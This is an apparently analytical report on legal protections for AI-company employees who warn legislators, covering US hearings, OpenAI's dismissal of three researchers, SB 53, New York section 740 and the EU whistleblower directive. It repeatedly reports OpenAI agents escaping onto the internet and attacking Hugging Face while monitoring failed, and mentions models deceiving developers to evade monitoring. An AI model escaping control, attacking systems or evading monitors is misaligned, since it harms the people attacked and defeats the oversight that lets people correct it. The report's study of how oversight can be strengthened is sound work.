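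The SEC rule does not cover conversations with Congress. Employees generally cannot sue under it, and if the SEC fines a company, the employee who was afraid to speak does not get her job or equity back. Still, a company that rewrites its agreements to satisfy the SEC may add a general exception for communicating with government bodies, and OpenAI seems to have done this.

### Senator Grassley's letter

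Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who later introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024. He asked what OpenAI had changed in its employee agreements and demanded documents to prove it. His staff had asked the company for the agreements twice in July but had not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Days before Grassley's letter, four Democratic senators and an independent had asked Altman to describe the company's safety practices and working conditions by 13 August, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*.

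OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois answered Grassley through the press. She said that the company had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents. She also said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency".

OpenAI's policy was an improvement for employees who wanted to contact the SEC. But lawyers do not usually call Congress an agency, so it is unclear whether the policy covered a call to Grassley's own staff. OpenAI probably did not mean to exclude them, since it was writing to reassure a senator, but an employee deciding whether to risk her job would still want the policy to name Congress.

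### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on "insiders' perspectives" on AI. The witnesses were William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta; and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher. None of them still worked at a frontier developer. Mitchell had moved to Hugging Face, and Toner and Harris worked at universities.

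Saunders, who had signed the "right to warn" letter, gave the most specific warning, testifying that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He asked for whistleblower protection, a clear government contact for whistleblowers, and independent testing of models. Toner also asked for whistleblower protection, outside audits, and rules requiring developers to disclose more. Harris called for binding law in place of voluntary promises. Mitchell made proposals on how AI systems should be documented and tested.

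Saunders had left OpenAI that February, so he could not tell the senators whether the company had since fixed the weaknesses. A current engineer could easily have answered, but only by discussing her employer's security at a televised hearing. A private session would have suited the subject better.

### Letters, a resignation and ignored warnings in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI developers signed a letter seeking an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

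Signing such a letter is safer than briefing a committee alone, because a company that punished every signer would lose staff it badly needs. However, lawmakers learn much less from a letter. They can see that many employees are worried, but they cannot ask the signers which test caused the worry or what the company did afterwards.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. The outside safety organisation METR had just published its report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he said reading it shocked him. He announced his departure in a series of social media posts, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Few people outside Anthropic had heard of him, but within days the heads of several AI companies agreed that development should slow down. Coxon's warning, like Kokotajlo's, was a forecast, and he did not accuse anyone of breaking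 the law.

According to the *New York Times* report that House Democrats cited in their letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI said on 29 October it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the two employees were right, although it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened. OpenAI's account of the conversation with them is not public.

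### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned former researchers and company officials about the dangers of AI. The council met as a committee of all 51 members for the first time since 2022 and had ten AI bills to consider, according to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026).

| Witness | Position | How they came to appear |
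|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | In person, voluntarily |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former researcher at OpenAI | Remotely, under subpoena |
| Alex Turner | Former researcher at Google DeepMind | Remotely, under subpoena |
| Logan Graham | Head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Remotely, after a warning of a subpoena |
| Morgan Dwyer | Head of policy development and operations at OpenAI | Remotely, after a warning of a subpoena |
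| Alice Friend | Director of AI and emerging technology policy at Google | Remotely, after a warning of a subpoena |
| Shane Cahill | AI policy director for legislation at Meta | Remotely, having agreed earlier |

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to take part in the hearing only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *we are racing to build and grow our own adversary* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend even after the council subpoenaed it, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. A subpoena can therefore get a reluctant company to attend, but not necessarily in time for the hearing.

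The subpoenas to Kokotajlo and Turner were probably friendly. Both had already criticised their former employers in public, and neither seems to have resisted.

The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that the company officials appeared by video, although Business Standard had forecast that the industry's critics and representatives would be in the same room. Coxon therefore did not have to face the officials in the chamber. They could still watch him, but that mattered little because he had already left Anthropic.

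The former employees described how their companies worked. According to Coxon, the developers now leave most of their programming to AI, and employees review the results less carefully than they used to. Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet before the Hugging Face attack. Turner testified that he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff were still reviewing them.

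Menin asked the company officials to quantify the worst risk. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that a risk of even 1 per cent would be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer had good reason not to give a figure, since it would have rested on very little evidence. But Turner had put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, and Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control, so the council could weigh those estimates and ask what they were based on. Officials who speak for a company also have good reason to avoid giving any estimate, because a regulator or a court might later quote it.

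### A share of the fines

One of the council's bills, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers part of any fine or penalty recovered from an AI company after they reported a violation. The SEC similarly pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A large reward could make up for lost salary and equity, and might persuade someone to report a violation who would otherwise have kept quiet.

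A reward is still a poor substitute for protection. The whistleblower gets nothing unless the company has broken a law, someone proves it and the company pays. This can take years, and the reward does not stop the company from dismissing her in the meantime. Coxon's testimony would have earned him nothing, because he was not reporting a violation. An engineer who tells the council that a model escaped, and that she expects its successor to escape too, would also earn nothing unless the escape broke a rule that carries a fine. Rewards could also tempt employees to stay silent until a problem becomes a punishable offence, although a legislature would rather hear about it earlier.

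### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. The company said they had mishandled confidential information. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had questioned OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, said it looked as though the company was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams.

The dispute was about models that write down less of their reasoning. Many AI systems work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers read this writing to learn what a model is trying to do. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior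 executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation. He says he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September, *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article about the design of OpenAI's latest model, Astra. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times.

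OpenAI says it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers say nobody has told them in writing what information they mishandled. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*. METR had hired him to help with its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for that inquiry, so Korbak at least had a reason to be in touch with him.

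Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. Almost a year earlier, she had asked the company to remove her access. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI did not object to the access itself, which makes it less clear what Wang did wrong.

OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. A new model design can be very valuable to a competitor, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that authorities had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic also keeps its designs from outside evaluators. Investigators can't check an employee's account against messages that have disappeared, though Korbak says that using disappearing messages is normal security practice in Silicon Valley.

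OpenAI could make its case more convincing by saying what kind of information left the company, without revealing the secret itself. No public evidence shows that the researchers were the source of the leak, and they deny it. OpenAI may also have honestly suspected them and been wrong. American employers can usually dismiss someone on a mistaken suspicion, so a court might never have to decide who was right.

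The dismissals have apparently frightened other staff. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. The three dismissed researchers wrote in an open letter that contact with outsiders had until then been an integral part of working at OpenAI, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including one to keep working with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

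In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. No public report shows that OpenAI has dismissed anyone for contacting a legislature.

### Why the recipient matters

Greenblatt was neither a legislator nor an official, which weakens the researchers' legal position. Neither section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the trade secret immunity mentions disclosures to an independent safety organisation. An employee who discloses a secret to such an organisation is in much the same legal position as if she had told a friend at another company, even if she is trying to prevent a disaster.

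Legislatures can also help a source in ways that Redwood Research cannot, such as by issuing a friendly subpoena. Courts may be reluctant to enforce a contract that keeps information from lawmakers, but they have less reason to protect a leak to a private group, even an expert one.

Section 806 would probably not have protected Balesni even if he had sent the proposal to a House committee. He was recommending an agreement between companies about a future technology, not reporting fraud or an existing breach of the law.

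The researchers' best argument might have rested on what they told their superiors. Several whistleblower laws protect internal complaints, and Korbak says he had complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. If a law modelled on the aviation statute covered such warnings, the timing would help Balesni show that his proposal contributed to his dismissal, because he made it in August and OpenAI dismissed him on 1 October. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him over the Signal messages anyway. Its case would be much weaker if colleagues who had never criticised its plans used the same settings and kept their jobs.

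### Congress responds

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to explain what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They sent 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer, according to Constantin.

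OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December, though it may have answered privately. The signers were in the House minority, so they could not force the company to respond. Once their party controls the committees in January 2027, a Democratic chair could subpoena OpenAI's records and question the three researchers in private. The researchers could then explain what they had shared with Greenblatt without disclosing it to OpenAI's competitors.

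California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit may make it easier for employees to report similar incidents, because an engineer who knows about an escaped model can now tell a government lawyer who has already alleged that such incidents broke the law. That makes her report look more like an ordinary disclosure of wrongdoing.

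Later that month, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios about growing fears that the companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Several senators demanded action within a day. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said "the people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm" and called for independent examiners there (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

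The senators relied on a news report because the staff had gone to journalists. An employee who speaks anonymously to the press hides her identity from her employer, at least for a time, and can reach every senator at once. However, senators cannot question an unnamed source or judge how much she knows. Federal whistleblower laws for private employees also generally offer less protection for leaks to the press than for reports to Congress. Some of the staff believed engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models, and a committee could have asked each group for its evidence.

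It is unclear whether Congress will act on any of this. Democrats will get a chance to write AI rules in 2027 and may win some Republican votes, but President Donald Trump has resisted measures that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### What developers let their staff say

The developers' written promises are strongest when an employee reports a breach of the law to a regulator. In 2024 OpenAI described its whistleblower policy as protecting the right to make "protected disclosures". If the phrase has its usual legal meaning, the company promised little more than to obey existing law. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law. Neither promise clearly covers an engineer who tells a legislative committee that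 a lawful test was dangerous.

Anthropic made a broader promise about criticism in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would manage the risks of its models. It promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement term it did use would have to allow employees to raise those concerns and to reveal that the term existed. An Anthropic engineer could therefore say publicly that she thought the company's monitoring was too weak. The promise did not free her to disclose confidential test results, which a legislative committee would probably need to judge whether she was right.

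Both companies have also written rules for talking to outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems. It told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. An engineer therefore has a fairly clear idea of what she may tell METR, but this guidance doesn't extend to anyone else.

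OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, one of the three, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee the company has not approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

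These conditions may help prevent leaks and stop evaluators from publishing gossip. They also mean that an unapproved employee cannot use Apollo to raise a concern without her employer finding out. If lawmakers asked Apollo what OpenAI's engineers thought, it might have little to tell them beyond what the company had confirmed.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Employees need equally clear rules for dealing with lawmakers. OpenAI could make its policy clearer by naming legislators and their staff alongside government agencies, and by stating whether employees may give lawmakers forecasts and opinions as well as reports of violations.

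## State and European laws that cover AI employees today

New York's general whistleblower law lets employees take some warnings to members of Congress, state legislators, city councillors and their staff. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, passed a law for AI employees in 2025 that does not list legislatures among those they may tell. An AI engineer who briefs lawmakers may therefore be safer under New York's general law than under California's AI law. Illinois has largely copied California's law, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to AI. Congress could still override the state laws.

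### SB 53 in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outsiders can't always tell which developers meet this definition. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

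SB 53's main protection is for "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Most of these incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a much greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. LawAI thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. The safety engineer whose model escaped probably qualifies, but an AI company employee who disclosed research she had not worked on, as Frances Haugen did with research on child safety, might not. Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

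A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, or company activities that create a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

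- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and worries that it will deter whistleblowers, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new technology so exactly. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count, however large. Even $1 billion in damage may not be enough, since the employee must also believe there is a danger to health or safety.

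Still, SB 53 suits forecasts better than most whistleblower laws do, because it covers risks, which have not happened yet. The engineer expects the next model to escape too, and escaping control is on the list. She needs only reasonable cause for her belief. But she may have good evidence that the model will escape and very little about how many people it would then hurt.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, "a federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority". LawAI suggests it may not include members of Congress, and the phrase does seem to describe a regulator better than a legislator.

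California's attorney general can choose to pass an employee's report to the state's legislators after considering any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. From 1 January 2027, he must also send them an anonymized yearly summary of employees' reports. But SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who answers legislators' questions about her report.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except any the employee has accused. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously.

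If the company retaliates, the employee can sue under the contributing-factor test and ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the reprisal would frighten her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For an engineer with 60 days left on her visa, getting her job back quickly would be worth more than compensation two years later. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for lacking a proper deadline for claims and proper remedies.

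SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. A non-disclosure agreement could still restrict what an employee tells anyone not on the law's list of protected recipients.

### Reports of illegality in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects employees in every industry and job. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, so the section does not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law. They may give the information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry".

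A legislative committee holding a hearing fits those last words well, and the section covers giving the committee information as well as testifying before it. A call to a committee staffer before any inquiry has begun fits them less well. The section also covers an employee whose employer punishes her because it believes she "may disclose" something, so a company can't avoid the section by dismissing her the day before a hearing.

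SB 53 made this older law more useful by giving AI developers new duties, so employees have more kinds of violations to report. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the engineer's company promised in its framework to monitor every test and did not monitor hers, her criticism of the monitoring becomes a report of illegality. Haugen's lawyers did something similar with Facebook's statements to investors. Both approaches are weaker when the company has promised little, because the employee then has fewer violations to report.

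Section 1102.5 also does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. This exception could be serious for AI staff, because a developer would probably claim that test results and details of its monitoring are trade secrets. The federal trade secret immunity does not prevent dismissal. SB 53's employee section has no such exception, so an employee has a reason to rely on that section where she can.

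The civil penalty for breaking section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per employee and goes to the employee. LawAI contrasts this with the $1 million that a large developer can pay for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. Lost pay and legal fees would cost the company more than the penalty.

### California's protection for legislative witnesses

California's *Government Code section 9414* separately makes it a misdemeanour to dismiss someone, or threaten to, because she "is, was, or may become a witness before a committee" of the legislature, according to Public.Law's copy, checked in August 2026. It is also a misdemeanour for an employer to harass her for the same reason, or for anyone to coerce her not to appear.

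The section applies whatever the engineer talks about, so it protects her forecast and her opinion of the monitoring as much as her statement that the model escaped. Unlike the British Act of 1892, it also applies before she testifies. It might protect her after a private conversation with a state senator if her manager dismissed her because he expected a committee to call her next, but probably not if he was only angry about the conversation.

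The section is narrow, however. Justia's *2009 California Government Code* (2009) shows that "committee" means a committee of California's own Senate or Assembly, so the section does not cover testimony to Congress. An employer may still dismiss a witness "for cause", and a prosecutor has to prove the employer's motive. The usual maximum penalty for a misdemeanour in California is six months in jail and a fine of $1,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a day.

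That chapter of the code does not give the witness a right to sue. But California courts allow claims over dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy set out in a statute, and her lawyer would probably argue that section 9414 sets out such a policy. Another California law protects the right to tell legislative committees about "improper governmental activities", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, but an AI company's private tests are not governmental activities.

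### New York Labor Law 740

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers ordinary employees, former employees and individual contractors. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* gives the full text. An employee may report an activity, policy or practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the law sets no minimum number of expected casualties.

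She can report to a "public body", which the section defines as including Congress, any state legislature, any elected local body, and "any member or employee thereof". The definition also covers committees. She can therefore report to a senator or a senator's aide, at a hearing or in a private conversation. None of the American laws described so far gives a private company's employee such a wide choice of lawmakers.

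The section does make her speak to her employer first. Before she discloses something to a public body, she must try in good faith to tell a supervisor about it and give the company a reasonable chance to correct it. She can skip this step if:

- the danger is imminent and serious;
- she reasonably believes that the company would destroy or conceal evidence;
- a child's welfare is at risk;
- she reasonably believes that someone would be physically harmed;
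- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The last exception may help the engineer, because her team shut the model down together and her supervisor presumably knows what happened. If she does have to tell her supervisor, the company will know whom to suspect when a senator asks questions. This duty applies only when she makes a disclosure on her own initiative, not when she gives information to a public body that is already investigating the practice. A committee can therefore spare her this risk by opening an inquiry before it questions her.

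An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. The section also forbids threats to report her or her family to the immigration authorities, though it cannot extend a work visa. Her claim is harder to prove than one under SB 53, because the section has no contributing-factor test and the employer has a defence if it acted for some other reason. If her case had no basis in law or fact, the court can make her pay the employer's legal costs.

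An engineer has to tie her forecast to something the company is doing. A careful engineer would say "we are testing the next model with the monitoring that failed last time," which describes a practice, rather than "our next model will probably escape," which describes a future event.

### The RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not itself protect employees. Accounts of it differ because its text changed. The National Law Review described a ban on retaliation against employees who warned the developer or the attorney general, but the governor signed a replacement text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. None of the ten sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deals with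 employees.

The RAISE Act leaves rights under other laws intact, so section 740 still covers AI employees in New York. The Act also adds to the violations they can report. For example, a developer will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and an employee who tells a legislator that her company missed the deadline will be reporting a breach of law.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) includes employee protections. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Its whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

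The main employee section in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's and uses the same definition of a covered employee and threshold for catastrophe. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who can receive employees' reports, but it doesn't add a legislature. It also leaves out California's contributing-factor test and temporary orders, and the act gives no one a right to sue over breaches.

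SB 315 partly makes up for this by adding a sentence to Illinois' general Whistleblower Act, which employees can sue under. The sentence forbids retaliation against any employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law, and it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it protects a worker who tells a state senator, a city councillor or perhaps even a journalist. A court might read it more narrowly because three of the four older provisions in the same section name recipients, though the fourth, which concerns a different statute, does not. The new sentence doesn't protect a worker who discloses a danger that breaks no law.

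### Whom the engineer can tell

The table shows how the California and New York laws apply to the engineer's warning that a model escaped, its successor may also escape, and the monitoring is too weak. It assumes that no one has broken the law, that she has reasonable cause to believe the danger meets her state's standard and, for New York, that she has already told her supervisor.

| Listener | Employed in California | Employed in New York |
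|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | Unclear: SB 53 does not define "a federal authority" (section 1107.1(a)) | Protected: section 740(1)(d)(i) names members of Congress |
| Congressional committee staffer | Unclear: same clause | Protected: same clause, which includes employees |
| State legislator, in private | Not protected: section 1107.1(a) lists no state legislature | Protected: section 740(1)(d)(i) |
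| State legislative committee, as a witness | Protected, but only by the criminal law: section 9414 | Protected: section 740(2)(b) |
| City councillor | Not protected: section 1107.1(a) lists no local body | Protected: section 740(1)(d)(i) |
| State attorney general | Protected: section 1107.1(a) | Protected: section 740(1)(d)(iv) |
| Her manager | Protected: section 1107.1(a) | Protected: section 740(2)(a) |

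She would have more protection in California if she had evidence of a breach of law. Section 1102.5 would then probably protect her for giving it to a committee of Congress or a city council that was holding an inquiry, unless the company could show that she had revealed trade secrets. Her protection for speaking privately with one state legislator would be unclear rather than absent, because a single legislator may not count as an agency or a body conducting an inquiry.

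Which law covers the engineer generally depends on where she works, so she cannot choose the better law by meeting a senator in New York. Most of the leading developers' safety staff work in California.

### The European Union's whistleblower directive

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements it through its own law, so the details vary. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders who learn of a breach through their work. It also protects colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in their place. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not protect relatives, because both partners in San Francisco area couples often work in AI. Section 1102.5 does protect an employee from retaliation over a relative's report, but only if the report was about illegal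 activity.

The directive covers breaches of law, including potential breaches that are very likely to occur, but not dangers that are entirely lawful. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep the models secure. An engineer in Paris could therefore argue that weak monitoring of a model that had already escaped once was a breach, or soon would be.

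An employee can report a breach inside the company or go straight to a competent authority, a body her country has designated to receive such reports. She can also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025, the office opened an encrypted channel that lets whistleblowers answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. For about the first eight months, the directive did not protect people against reprisals if they used the channel to report only a breach of the AI Act.

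The directive sets stricter conditions for protecting public disclosure. An employee is protected if she has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority might be colluding with the company.

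A report to a parliament does not fit clearly into any of these categories. National parliaments are not normally competent authorities, and the directive's preamble lists elected officials alongside the media as examples of people through whom someone might make information public. If a court followed the preamble, the engineer would have to meet the conditions for public disclosure even to speak privately to one member of the French parliament. She might be better protected if she spoke to a member of the European Parliament, because the directive also covers reports to "relevant" EU institutions, but "relevant" seems to mean bodies that can act on a breach. A member state can give more protection than the directive requires, so the safest course is to check national law or report to the AI Office first.

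Once she qualifies for the directive's protection, she has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it had justified reasons for harming her that were unconnected with the report. No contract can waive her rights, and she may disclose a trade secret if she meets the directive's conditions and reasonably believes that this is necessary to reveal the breach. The directive would do little for a colleague whom the same company dismissed in San Francisco.

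### Claims under the new laws

No claim under SB 53's employee provisions appears to have become public by December 2026. The law had been in force for less than a year, and a dispute could have ended in a settlement or gone to private arbitration. SB 315's employee provisions had not taken effect, so nobody could have sued under them yet. There also seems to be no public case that applies the EU directive to a breach of the AI Act.

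Two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, might have had a claim based on what they say they told the company internally. SB 53 could protect those conversations if the two were covered employees working in California and the people they told had authority over them. They would still have to show that they reasonably believed OpenAI's activities posed a specific danger or violated SB 53. That would be difficult for Balesni, whose proposal was about models that developers had not yet built.

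## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would let AI workers throughout the United States bring claims against employers who punish them for taking certain warnings to members or committees of Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460, and MeriTalk named Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, as its leaders. The bill would protect much of what a safety engineer might want to tell a senator, but not her advice on legislation.

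### Who could report, and what

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. This coverage is broader than that of California's SB 53, which protects only frontier developers' risk staff. The federal bill would also protect a contractor who tests models for a month, and apparently even a nurse who reports a dangerous AI system at her hospital.

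These workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", which is a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. They wouldn't have to show that a theft is likely or would hurt anyone. William Saunders testified in 2024 that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced systems, which fits this definition closely. The definition would cover the engineer's escaped model only if the escape revealed a weakness that could let someone take it.

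They could also report an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Courts judge such a danger by its likelihood, timing and seriousness. The bill lacks California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, which Sayidali and colleagues think makes it better suited to the uncertain risks of advanced AI.

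The worker needs only a reasonable belief that she is reporting a vulnerability or a violation. Luskin describes this requirement as good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter because an honest belief can still be unreasonable.

### Whom they could tell

The bill would protect reports to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", as well as to regulators, law enforcement agencies and the Attorney General. It would also protect a worker who tells her supervisor, or anyone else at the company she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. She could go to Congress without telling the company first, whereas New York's section 740 normally requires workers to notify their employer beforehand.

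A separate clause protects people who start, testify in or assist an investigation by Congress related to such information. This would cover transcribed interviews and depositions as well as public hearings. It might not cover help given to a caucus, because a caucus inquiry is probably not an investigation by Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and that it plans to call on members' contacts in industry when AI systems malfunction. An engineer who took such a call from a member would be speaking to a listed recipient, even if the investigation clause did not apply.

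The bill's list of recipients does not include state legislators or city councillors, so it would not have protected a current employee who testified alongside Jacob Coxon at the New York City Council. Section 740 might have protected her if she worked in New York. The bill contains no clause overriding state law, so she could use whichever law suited her disclosure.

### Complaints, remedies and contracts

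The bill prohibits employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, harassing or blacklisting a worker for making a protected report. It also covers "post-employment" terms, so a company could not lawfully warn other developers against hiring her after she left. However, the report must be a "lawful act", and a company might argue that she broke the law when she obtained the documents she handed over.

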